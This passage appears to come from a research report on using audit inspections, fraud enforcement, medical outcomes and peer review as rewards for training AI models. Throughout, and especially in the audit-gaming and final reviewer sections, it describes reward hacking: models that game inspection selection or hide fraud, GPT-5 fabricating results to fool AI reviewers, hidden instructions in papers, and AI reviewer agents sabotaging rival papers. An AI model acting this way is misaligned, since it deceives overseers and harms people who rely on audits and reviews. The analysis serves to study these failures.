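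Much of the recent work on health records avoids these problems by asking the model for a forecast or another answer that a program can check. Lin, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Llama model on medical calculations from patients' notes, such as risk scores. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy from 9.7% to 41.3%, or to 52.0% when it was first trained on about 2,000 worked examples. The examples helped most with converting doses between drugs, which the original model almost never got right.

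In *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used real patient outcomes to score a model's predictions. The model reads a patient's history as a sequence of medical events and writes possible continuations. In training, a continuation earned a reward of 1 if it correctly predicted whether the patient returned to hospital within 30 days and 0 if it didn't. For a new patient, the forecast is the share of 20 continuations that include a readmission.

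Reinforcement learning raised the small model's AUC for predicting readmissions from 0.739 to 0.752, where 0.5 is guessing. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, given the same histories in English and three examples, reached 0.687. But ordinary supervised training of the small model for this one task reached 0.749, so reinforcement learning added little accuracy there. More interestingly, reinforcement learning on readmissions also improved the model's forecasts of deaths in hospital and returns to intensive care.

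As with forecasts of court rulings, a program can score every continuation against what happened. It couldn't do that for a recommended treatment that the patient never had. The forecast also depends on doctors continuing to treat patients as they did in the past. In one of the paper's examples, a cancer patient's record shows repeated stays for chemotherapy, and the model correctly forecasts the next one. Rewarding the model for preventing readmissions would have penalised that treatment.

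A reward based on patient survival can still be a reward for forecasting. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HCC-STAR, a liver-cancer model that ranks treatments and estimates how long each patient will live. The researchers trained it with GRPO on about 30,000 American cases, using a separate reward for each task. The survival reward depends on the accuracy of the estimate, so recommending a treatment that would help the patient live longer does not increase it. The researchers judged the treatment rankings against lists based on clinical guidelines.

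The training cases lacked much of the information a doctor would use, so the researchers had language models expand them into realistic medical notes. Liver specialists rated a sample of the notes as highly plausible. But a plausible detail about a patient's general health may not be true of the person whose survival is in the registry, and the model could learn false connections between such details and survival.

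Cui and colleagues report a median survival of 51 months for patients treated in line with HCC-STAR's advice, compared with 29 and 32 months under two sets of guidelines. They call this analysis "hypothetical", and confounding by indication could explain a lot of the gap. Surgeons operate on patients who are fit enough to survive an operation, so patients whose treatment matches a recommendation for surgery will tend to be those who would have lived longer anyway. The analysis also left out patients who died around the time of surgery, which biases the comparison toward whichever system recommends surgery more often.

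## Do audit inspections and enforcement actions find false accounts?

People outside a company may never find out that it invented sales, because its accounts may look just like honest ones, whereas a hospital knows when a heart patient dies.

An outside accounting firm audits a publicly traded American company's annual accounts before the company files them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The auditor can't check every transaction, so it tests a sample and also checks the company's safeguards, such as a rule that two people must approve each payment. It then gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all important respects.

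### The audit, the numbers and the people

Three kinds of verdict can follow an audit. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) may find that the auditor lacked the evidence for its opinion. The company may restate its accounts, correcting figures it has already published. Or the SEC may bring an enforcement action, accusing the company, its managers or its auditors of misconduct.

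These verdicts often differ. Suppose the auditor of a tractor maker should compare 60 invoices with delivery records but compares only 10. If every sale was real, the audit is still deficient, but the company has nothing to restate. At another company, the sales director forges orders, and a friend in the customer's office confirms them to the auditor. The auditor may follow every rule and still approve false accounts. A restatement doesn't prove misconduct. In 2005, many American retail and restaurant chains restated their accounts because they had misapplied the rules on leases.

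PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports serious deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits that inspectors reviewed in part. In one, of a consumer goods company, Deloitte hadn't tested any controls over the prices used to record some of the company's revenue, and one of its samples was too small. But none of the 64 inspections led to a finding that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors usually couldn't have determined whether they were, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but not its books.

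Inspection findings contain some information about the accounts. In *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (2019), Daniel Aobdia compared 15 measures that academics use to judge audits from public data with confidential results from PCAOB inspections and from accounting firms' reviews of their own audits. Three of the measures were linked to both kinds of review: restatements, audit fees, and profits just above zero. Inspectors therefore appear to detect more than poor paperwork, although part of the link with restatements may arise because an inspection sometimes prompts the company to restate.

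A model that carries out audits and is rewarded based on inspections would learn to produce files that satisfy inspectors. It would also learn useful habits in the process, such as taking large enough samples. But the forged orders would not lower its reward, because the file would contain the friend's confirmation.

### How the PCAOB chooses audits

Every year, the PCAOB inspects accounting firms that audit more than 100 public companies. It inspects most others at least once every three years. It mostly chooses audits of accounts that it thinks are especially likely to contain a serious error. Of the 64 Deloitte audits, it chose 48 by risk and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics chose the other four. Within each audit, inspectors concentrate on the difficult areas.

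The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies therefore doesn't estimate how many audits are deficient overall. The random selections could provide one, but there are too few of them. The PCAOB found no serious deficiencies in the 24 Deloitte audits it chose at random in 2024 and 2025, but the true rate among Deloitte's ordinary audits could still be as high as about 12%.

Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the latest rates, which come from inspections of 780 audits at 143 firms:

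| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, inspected annually | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller US firms outside the global networks | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

Before it fell, the Big Four's rate had risen from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*.

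### Better audits or an easier inspector?

During 2025 and 2026, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. The PCAOB also lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff in that period, according to Canadian Accountant. Its enforcement slowed after its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025. It completed 28 actions over audits in 2025 before she left and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

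In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a former regulator puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000, and suggests that the firms may have persuaded the new board or the SEC to remove findings. Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft inspection report before the board, and can then ask the SEC for a review. In July 2026 a large law firm told its clients there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings. The timing of the reports is also suspicious. The board dated all four firms' reports on the same day in 2025 but spread the dates over two months in 2026, and the last report was for EY, whose deficiency rate had dropped from 28% to 5%.

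The blog admits this is speculation, since the process is secret. The odds also assume that inspectors looked at similar audits in both years, and the PCAOB warns that the mix changes. Jha's figures show that some much smaller American firms improved even more, which favours for powerful firms alone wouldn't explain. General leniency wouldn't easily explain why the rate rose slightly at foreign members of the global networks. The auditors may really have improved. The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, says its staff are trying to find out why the results changed.

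A developer would need to know the answer before using the findings as rewards. Suppose that in both years 20% of the Big Four audits that inspectors reviewed were deficient, and the inspectors criticised no sound audits. If they caught every deficient audit in 2024, the 8% rate in 2025 would mean they missed three in five that year. J would have fallen from 1 to 0.4, but the average reward would have risen, so the developer might think the model had become a better auditor.

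Logothetis wants inspectors to rely on accounting firms' internal assessments to identify risky clients, which he said could allow the PCAOB to inspect more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). The PCAOB also created five specialist enforcement units in November 2026, according to Prickett's *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (2026). Verdicts from before and after these changes may not be comparable.

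### How much fraud stays hidden

Enforcement actions concern false accounts more directly than inspections do, but someone has to discover the fraud first. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2024) estimates how many frauds go undiscovered, using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after the fraud at its client Enron.

Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to go through the old accounts carefully and none to protect Andersen's reputation. Investors, journalists and regulators were watching these companies closely too. Frauds that had begun before the collapse were therefore more likely to come out at former Andersen clients than at other companies. If the two groups had been equally dishonest, then

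share of frauds normally discovered ≤ discovery rate at other companies ÷ discovery rate at former Andersen clients

If old frauds came to light at 2% of other companies and 6% of former Andersen clients, for example, people would normally discover at most a third of frauds, and less than a third if the extra scrutiny missed some.

The method assumes that Andersen's clients were not unusually dishonest. Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey found in 2004 that large companies audited by Andersen had not restated their accounts significantly more often than those audited by its main rivals.

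Dyck and colleagues concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. They estimated that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a confidence interval from 7% to 14%.

Suppose a developer trains a model to prepare company accounts and rewards it whenever nobody discovers a fraud. If two thirds of frauds go undetected and nobody wrongly accuses an honest company, J is about 0.33, far better than for malpractice claims. Using only SEC enforcement would give a lower J, because the SEC doesn't pursue every fraud discovered. A larger problem is that the undetected frauds are probably the better-hidden ones. As with silent patients, these selective labels would reward concealment as well as honesty, so a model that sometimes falsified accounts could raise its reward by hiding the fraud better.

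Enforcement is also slow. The food company Kraft Heinz improperly recorded savings on its costs from late 2015 until the end of 2018. It restated its accounts in June 2019, and the SEC announced charges in September 2021. A developer who collected enforcement records in 2020 would have labelled the accounts for all those years as clean. Leaving out recent filings reduces this error, but the model then learns from older accounting rules and older frauds.

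### One fraud in several databases

Developers have no single agreed list of even the known cases of misconduct. Researchers usually take their cases from databases of restatements, shareholder lawsuits or the SEC's Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases. In *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* (2017), Jonathan Karpoff, Allison Koester, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin checked four popular databases against detailed histories of 1,243 cases in which regulators had taken action over false financial reports. They found that a study's results can depend on which database the researcher used.

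The databases differ partly because they record different events. A restatement database includes honest mistakes, and an enforcement database omits frauds that the SEC never pursued. One fraud can also produce several enforcement releases, as the SEC charges the company, then its finance director, then the auditor. A developer who treats each release as a separate example would give that fraud extra weight in training. The date a database records for an event may also be long after the public first learned of the problem. If a developer uses that date to select filings from before the scandal, some of them may already discuss it.

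Combining the databases wouldn't reveal a fraud that nobody discovered, because all of them leave it out.

### Warnings that a company may fail

Auditors must issue a "going-concern" warning if they have substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for another year. Anyone can check this judgment within about a year by seeing whether the company survived, even if it received no warning.

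*Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (2013), by Elizabeth Carson and colleagues, reviews research on auditors' warnings that a company may fail. About 40% to 50% of companies that went bankrupt had received no such warning in their last audit report. Between 80% and 90% of companies that received one did not fail in the following year.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 companies go bankrupt, auditors issued warnings for half of those 100, and 85% of all companies with warnings survive. The auditors then issued warnings for 50 companies that failed and about 283 that survived. As predictors of bankruptcy, the warnings have a J of about 0.47, even though most companies that received one survived.

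Many of those 283 warnings may have been justified. Investors would want to know that a company has a 15% chance of failing, even though it will probably survive. If a developer penalised the model whenever it warned about a company that survived, the model would learn not to report such risks. It would be better to have the model estimate every company's probability of failure and reward it using the log score, as Turtel and colleagues did with news events.

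Once such a model advised real auditors, its forecasts could affect whether a company fails. A warning may frighten lenders into withdrawing their money, which then causes the failure. The model would earn a better score for confidently predicting a failure it had helped to cause.

### Knowing which audits will be inspected

KPMG did badly in PCAOB inspections in the early 2010s. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee, who brought a confidential list of KPMG audits that the regulator planned to inspect. Over the next two years, others leaked further inspection plans to the firm. According to the SEC's 2019 order, KPMG staff used this information to review selected audits and revise the working papers after the firm had issued its audit reports. Investors already had those reports, so the revisions came too late to give them a better audit. KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty.

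The same order describes a simpler trick with KPMG's internal training exams. Some staff discovered that the exam's web link contained the pass mark. They lowered it, and at times passed with fewer than 25% of their answers correct.

A model could learn from past inspections which audits the regulator usually inspects, even without a leaked list. Suppose it carries out 1,000 audits a year, and the regulator inspects 45 of the 100 riskiest and a random 15 of the other 900. The model loses one point for each careless audit that is inspected, and 0.05 points for the extra computing time each careful audit takes. Carelessness on a risky audit then loses it an average of 0.45 points, so careful work scores better. On the other audits, carelessness loses it less than 0.02 points, which is less than it loses by being careful. The regulator would have to inspect more than 45 of those 900 audits at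 random to make careful work score better there too.

This kind of gaming is hard to see in inspection results because the model would do good work on most of the audits that inspectors opened, so its deficiency rate would look low. Logothetis's plan could add a second problem if the model also wrote its firm's internal risk assessments, because it could make an inspection less likely by describing an audit as low-risk. Random selection protects against both problems, which is a reason to keep it even if risk-based inspections find more deficiencies.

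Companies can also influence the record of restatements, because their managers make the first decision about whether an error is material, meaning large or important enough to matter to investors. If it is, the company must withdraw its old accounts and publish corrected ones, which accountants call a "Big R" restatement. If the error is immaterial to the old accounts but correcting it all at once would distort the current year's, the company can revise the old figures the next time it publishes them. This is called a "little r" restatement, and it attracts much less attention.

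Paul Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, said in 2022 that little r restatements had grown from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. Errors may have become smaller, but Munter also warned that some companies' arguments for calling an error immaterial appeared to be biased. A model that drafts these arguments and loses reward for each Big R restatement would learn to argue persuasively that errors are immaterial.

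### Requiring a quotation

In *VERA-8B*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a small language model to read a company's filings and flag nine kinds of risk, including weak internal controls, doubtful revenue and possible failure. They didn't use the enforcement record directly as an answer key, because so many frauds are missing from it. A later enforcement action shows that the period deserves investigation, but it doesn't show that the filing contained any sign of trouble at the time, and the absence of an action doesn't show that the filing was clean.

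Liu and Chen used enforcement releases to find filings worth examining, then applied a rulebook based largely on auditing standards. A passage counts as evidence for a risk only if it passes four checks, each worth 0 or 1:

evidence = exact quotation × right section and context × supports this particular risk × (1 − old or already fixed)

A single failure makes the product 0. A passage can support a flag if the company writes that its financial controls "were ineffective" this year, but not if it writes that it fixed a weakness two years ago. When no passage in a filing can support a flag, the correct answer is to abstain, even if the SEC later charged the company.

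Liu and Chen first trained the model to imitate answers that followed these rules, then used GRPO with a six-part reward. The reward covered the format, the decision to flag or abstain, the risk categories, the quotations, whether each quotation supported its category, and the penalties for different mistakes. The training gave more weight to the parts on which the answers in a group still differed.

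They tested the model on 310 filings from companies that it hadn't seen in training. The F1 score below balances the share of flagged filings that deserved a flag against the share of deserving filings that the model found:

| Model | F1 for flagging filings | Claims without valid evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 13.0% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without this training | 65.8% | 16.0% |
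| Llama after imitation | 94.7% | 3.2% |
| VERA-8B, after imitation and GRPO | 95.3% | 3.1% |

Imitation produced almost all of the improvement. GRPO reduced the number of missed filings from five to three, a difference that could easily be chance. The original Llama also scored low partly because only 10% of its answers were in the required format, and Liu and Chen counted the rest as failures.

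VERA-8B missed three of the 94 filings that should have been flagged and wrongly flagged six of the other 216, which gives a J of about 0.94. But whether a filing should have been flagged was based on the rulebook. The result therefore shows that the model learned to apply the rulebook, which DeepSeek hadn't trained on, but not that it can find false accounts. The sales director with the forged orders wouldn't mention them in the annual report, so there would probably be no passage from the rulebook to quote, and VERA-8B would get full marks for abstaining.

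The evidence rule is still useful because a reviewer can look up the quotation and decide whether it supports the flag. Liu and Chen also had the system send uncertain cases to a person. The system handled 258 of the 310 test filings automatically and got about 2% of these wrong, judged by the rulebook. They did not certify that it would rarely let a false result through, because it failed their stricter statistical test for this.

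### A test in which every company is guilty

*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) takes more of its answers directly from enforcement. Its tests for language models draw on 84 SEC cases, using companies' original filings, corrected accounts where available, and the SEC's descriptions of the misconduct.

In one test, a model receives the original and corrected figures and management's explanation of the results, and classifies the explanation as misleading or not. GPT-5.5 was correct in all 34 cases. In another test, the model receives only a passage from the company's original discussion of its results and classifies it as misleading or not. GPT-5.5 was correct in 4.1% of 294 cases. The best model, a version of Qwen that reasons before answering, was correct in 24.5%.

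The correct answer in every case was "misleading", so a program that always gave that answer without reading anything would have scored 100% on both tests. The scores measure how often each model answered "misleading" for companies that the SEC went on to accuse, but not whether it can tell a dishonest company from an honest one. J can't be calculated because neither test included honest companies, which are needed to measure the rate of false accusations.

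The gap between the two tests is still informative. A model given the corrected figures can detect that something was wrong, but before the fraud comes out it has only management's account, which may read like any other company's. Some of those passages may not contain enough information for anyone to recognise the fraud, so "not misleading" could be a reasonable answer even though the benchmark marks it as wrong.

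In another test, the models read the SEC's description of the misconduct and chose one of five types of manipulation. GPT-5.5 did best, with 52.2% correct. Always choosing the most common type, improper timing of revenue, would have scored about 37%. This skill could help an investigator sort known cases, but the SEC can only describe misconduct that someone has already uncovered.

If a developer used the misleading-or-not answers as rewards, a model would quickly learn to call every company's accounts misleading. Its answers would then all get the same reward, and GRPO would have no differences to learn from. Adding honest companies would prevent this, but the developer would have to choose them from companies nobody has caught. By Dyck and colleagues' estimates, about 7% of large companies that appear clean in a given year are committing fraud, and training would penalise the model for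 correctly suspecting them.

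## Do peer reviewers recognise good work?

Peer reviewers do the same kind of work as the people they judge, unlike PCAOB inspectors, who work for a regulator. In RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology, a radiologist reading a patient's new scan also looks at the previous one and scores the colleague's report on it from 1 (agreement) to 3 (an error that a radiologist should usually avoid). In England and Wales, experienced lawyers read a sample of files from firms that do publicly funded legal aid work and grade them from 1 (excellent) to 5 (failing). An American accounting firm that audits private companies has another firm review some of its work, normally every three years, and gets a pass, a pass with deficiencies or a fail. Researchers review each other's papers and grant applications.

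These reviewers work from different kinds of evidence. The second radiologist has the original image. The legal aid reviewer has the first lawyer's notes of a meeting but can't hear what the client said, and the reviewer of a research paper normally reads it without repeating the experiments.

Research conferences can test their reviewers unusually directly by sending the same paper to two committees and comparing their decisions. However, legal and medical review is closer to the work a developer would want to train an AI to do.

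### One paper, two committees

In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, picked about 10% of submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, in which the committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the paper.

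| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Reviewers did better than chance, but another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. In 2021, two committees reached unanimous but opposite decisions on 24 papers. In two cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

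Rejections look much more reliable than acceptances in the table only because the conference rejects most papers. A committee that accepted 22.7% of papers at random would reject 77.3% of the papers the other committee accepted and accept 22.7% of the papers the other committee rejected. Both actual figures for 2021 were about a third lower. The experiment therefore gives a developer no reason to trust rejections and ignore acceptances.

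Disagreement rates seem similar at more recent conferences. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores from another conference, ICLR, and estimated that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. The true rate may be a little higher, because the method underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment.

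Two committees' decisions are also enough for a rough estimate of J, the Youden index. Suppose a share q of papers deserve acceptance, and the committees make mistakes independently and at the same rates. Then

share that one committee accepts = q(1 − FN) + (1 − q)FP

share that both accept = q(1 − FN)² + (1 − q)FP²

In 2021, these shares were 22.7% and 11.2%. If 22.7% of papers also deserved acceptance, a committee rejected about 32% of the good papers and accepted about 9% of the others, so J was about 0.59, higher than the 0.45 for payments on malpractice claims.

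But the calculation treats anything the committees agree on as quality. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by counting references. They would agree every time, and the formula would give a J of 1 even if the number of references had nothing to do with a paper's quality.

### Scores and later influence

Cortes and Lawrence checked whether reviewers had picked the right papers in 2014 by counting citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers and poor at spotting strong ones.

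The comparison may be unfair to the reviewers. Nearly all the accepted papers had high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation even if the scores are sound. In addition, citations measure influence, which a flawed paper can have. Still, one rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Among accepted papers, reviewers' stated confidence was the best predictor of citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations. A reward model trained on reviews could easily learn the same association, and writing clearly would be easier for a language model than coming up with a better idea.

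Grant reviewers have a similar problem near the funding cut-off. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which found that grants with better review scores tended to lead to more citations. A reanalysis found that this held only for the top 2% of scores. Between the top 2% and the top 20%, where the cut-off usually falls, scores barely predicted citations.

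### How many reviewers would be enough?

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications under realistic conditions and found no agreement on the applications' quality. Pier said that each reviewer was consistent, but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*). All of the applications had eventually won funding, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, so the reviewers might have agreed more if the set had included some hopeless ones.

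Discussion can make reviewers on the same panel agree more without making different panels agree. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. A developer who saw only one panel's final scores would think the experts' verdict was reliable.

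Averaging more independent reviews does reduce the noise. If a single review has reliability r, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications themselves, then the average of k reviews has reliability

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) estimated the reliability of a single review (r) at 0.18 to 0.29 for four Norwegian funders, whose records contained 134,991 reviews. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. If expert reviews of legal memos were equally noisy, scoring one GRPO group of 16 memos to that standard would take 128 to 224 reviews.

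Choosing specialist reviewers or correcting for harsh ones would do little to reduce disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing every reviewer's habitual harshness or leniency would reduce it by only about 1.5%. Reviewers chosen for specialist knowledge disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, perhaps because they noticed more things that experts can reasonably argue about.

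### The name on the paper

Reviewers share a preference for famous authors, and averaging their judgements can't remove it. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with an early-career researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's name.

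More people agreed to review the paper when it carried the laureate's name, so the groups of reviewers may have differed slightly, but that seems unlikely to explain a 42-point gap. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 71 computer science conferences and found fewer papers by newcomers at those that showed reviewers the authors' names.

Hiding names from the reward model would help, but some signs of prestige would remain in the text. A model could learn to raise its reward by mentioning a well-known laboratory or citing the field's leading figures, just as a lawyer's memo might score higher if it sounded like the work of an expensive firm.

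### A reviewer model that rewards a writer model

*CycleResearcher* (Weng et al., 2025) used simulated peer review as a reward for writing research papers. The researchers first trained a model, CycleReviewer, to imitate human reviewers' comments and scores. A second model, also called CycleResearcher, then wrote papers for CycleReviewer to score. Training made the second model more likely to write the kinds of paper that scored well than the kinds that scored badly, and the researchers repeated the cycle several times.

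In simulated reviews, CycleResearcher's papers scored close to preprints by human experts, which averaged 5.24, but below papers accepted by a conference, which averaged 5.69. These scores came from AI reviewers, so they can't establish that human experts would see the same quality. Some of the gain could come from learning what the reviewer model scores highly.

Human reviewers have judged papers from another system, The AI Scientist, which runs its own experiments. *AI Scientist Passes Workshop Review* reports that the system's developers submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold. They withdrew all three after the review, as planned. An AI-written paper can therefore satisfy human reviewers at a workshop, but a result from a different system doesn't show whether CycleReviewer's rewards made papers better.

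### Scoring like a human and finding mistakes

A better reviewer model might make a better reward. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trained a small model to investigate a paper one section at a time. The model keeps a log of the paper's claims and its own questions, updates it while reading, and must cite log entries for every strength or weakness in its review. For example, if the introduction describes a method as working in many fields but the experiments cover only one, the model should record the gap.

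The researchers trained ProReviewer with GRPO, after a period of imitating a larger model. Part of the reward checks that the model follows the required steps and completes the review. Another part comes from a language model that judges whether the criticism is detailed and refers to specific parts of the paper. The rest compares the model's score with the human reviewers' average, and on a 10-point scale it is

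1 − |model's score − human average| ÷ 9

A model still gets 0.89 on this part when it is a full point off, so it could do well by giving nearly every paper a middling score.

Fang and colleagues also tested whether reviewers could find mistakes. They used 115 papers into which Gurevych and another researcher, Nils Dycke, had inserted one logical error each, for instance a conclusion that didn't follow from the results. A reviewer got credit if its list of weaknesses mentioned the error. The four small systems in this table all started from the same model, Qwen3-8B, and trained on the same papers:

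| AI reviewer | Match with human scores | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | 0.88 | 27% |
| ReviewRL | 0.89 | 17% |
| DeepReview | 0.85 | 5% |
| CycleReviewer | 0.84 | 2% |
| AI-Scientist-v2, on a much larger model | 0.83 | 21% |

All five reviewers gave scores close to the human average, yet one found more than ten times as many errors as another. If CycleReviewer's scores miss faulty reasoning as often as its written comments do, a model trained to write papers that score well would gain almost nothing by reasoning correctly. Even ProReviewer's reviews left out nearly three quarters of the errors, including some it had recorded in its log. The test doesn't penalise false alarms, so it favours reviewers that make many complaints.

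Five experienced human reviewers compared the systems' reviews of 50 papers. They preferred ProReviewer's reviews to every other system's for usefulness to the authors, technical depth and reference to specific parts of the paper. In a separate check of 120 of ProReviewer's criticisms and compliments, 84% both followed from the log and rested on an accurate reading of the paper. One common failure was reading a number from the wrong row or column of a table.

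### What counts as a correct review?

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, avoided using scores. They point out that the public score usually dates from after authors have replied to the review, so it may no longer match the reviewer's original criticism. Their model, InternReviewer, searches an archive of earlier research before writing a review. Its argument earns the most credit when a separate model finds the review similar to a human's review of the same paper. Other rewards cover format, length, a moderate amount of searching, and citing only papers that the search found.

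The citation check worked well. The average score rose from −0.82 before training to 0.86, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a review with any invented reference scores −1. But a real reference may not support the point it appears beside, and the same problem applies to the models that Hu and colleagues rewarded for citing genuine statutes.

The evidence on similarity to human reviews is mixed. InternReviewer scored higher than GPT-5.2 on the similarity model that had supplied its training reward, but lower on a second model that played no part in training (0.90 compared with 0.95). InternReviewer had improved on its starting point by both measures, but some of its lead on the first probably came from fitting that particular model.

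Similarity to a human review is also a doubtful measure of correctness when reviewers disagree. Suppose one reviewer objects that an experiment had no control group, and a second reviewer of the same paper praises the experiment. If the model made the first reviewer's objection, its reward would rise in the training example based on that review and fall in the one based on the second. If both reviewers missed a fatal error in a proof, a model that pointed it out would get no credit, and its review would be less like theirs.

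Other models trained to review papers earn rewards for covering a range of topics. In *REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026), the quality reward adds up scores for nine features of a review, such as criticism, praise and discussion of methods. Further rewards encourage the model to agree with background notes about the reviewed paper's figures and novelty. During training, criticism tended to fall when praise or agreement with the novelty notes rose. A review can therefore score highly without stating whether the paper's main claim is true.

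*APRES* (2026) found that AI reviewers' decisions were more consistent than those of the NeurIPS committees, both between different language models and between two runs of the same model. This consistency makes AI reviewers a less noisy source of rewards. It could also mean that the models share blind spots, so a second model would rarely catch the first one's mistakes.

### Invented results, hidden instructions and friendly reviewers

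*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily a model could fool AI reviewers without doing any research. GPT-5 invented experimental results and wrote papers around them, using tricks such as exaggerating improvements, comparing against weak methods and hiding a gap in a proof. Three other OpenAI models reviewed the papers. The researchers set the acceptance threshold using 200 real ICLR submissions.

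The most successful approach got 82.0% of the invented papers accepted. The reviewers often noted something suspicious but still gave the paper an acceptable score. Asking them specifically to look for fabrication helped only slightly, and they detected it barely better than chance. These reviewers are older models, and current ones may do better. But GPT-5 had no information about the reviewers and got no feedback from them. A model trained on their scores would have thousands of chances to learn which inventions they accept.

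Authors can also include instructions to an AI reviewer in their papers. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 report that some real preprints contained hidden instructions. For example, a person can't see white text on a white page, but a model that reads the file's text can. A developer can remove hidden text before the review, but an ordinary-looking sentence that happens to have the same effect is harder to remove.

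When reviewers are human, authors can also arrange for a friend to review their paper. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated conferences in which reviewers could give allies the top score or mark down rivals. They set up the simulation to produce about as much disagreement as the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Each 1% of reviews that were dishonest changed 4.4% of the accepted list when reviewers favoured allies, and 0.7% when they sabotaged rivals. However, sabotage reduced the correlation between scores and quality by 0.20, while favours hardly affected it.

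How much a group of allies gained depended on how the conference assigned reviewers. Suppose an author has 19 allies among 9,999 other reviewers, and each paper gets four reviewers. With random assignment, the chance that at least one is an ally is about

4 × 19 ÷ 9,999 = 0.8%

If reviewers can ask for particular papers and each ally's request succeeds 30% of the time, the chance is at least

1 − 0.7^19 = 99.9%

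In the simulation, the group got 0.24% of its papers accepted through favours when papers were assigned to reviewers at random, and 71.0% when allies could ask to review them. US accounting firms generally choose their own peer reviewers, which is closer to the second arrangement.

The researchers then had language models act as reviewers and gave them the option of sabotage. DeepSeek agents that belonged to a group of allies sabotaged outsiders at 75% of their opportunities, compared with 12% for agents outside the groups. The allied agents' goal was to get their group's papers accepted, but when the researchers told them to care only about their own papers, they still sabotaged outsiders 39% of the time. Qwen agents showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

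This was a game with explicit rules and an obvious way to cheat, so real AI reviewers might behave better. Still, a developer who has several models write legal memos and review each other's work would be wise to assign reviewers at random and hide who wrote each memo.

### Work that the reviewer never sees

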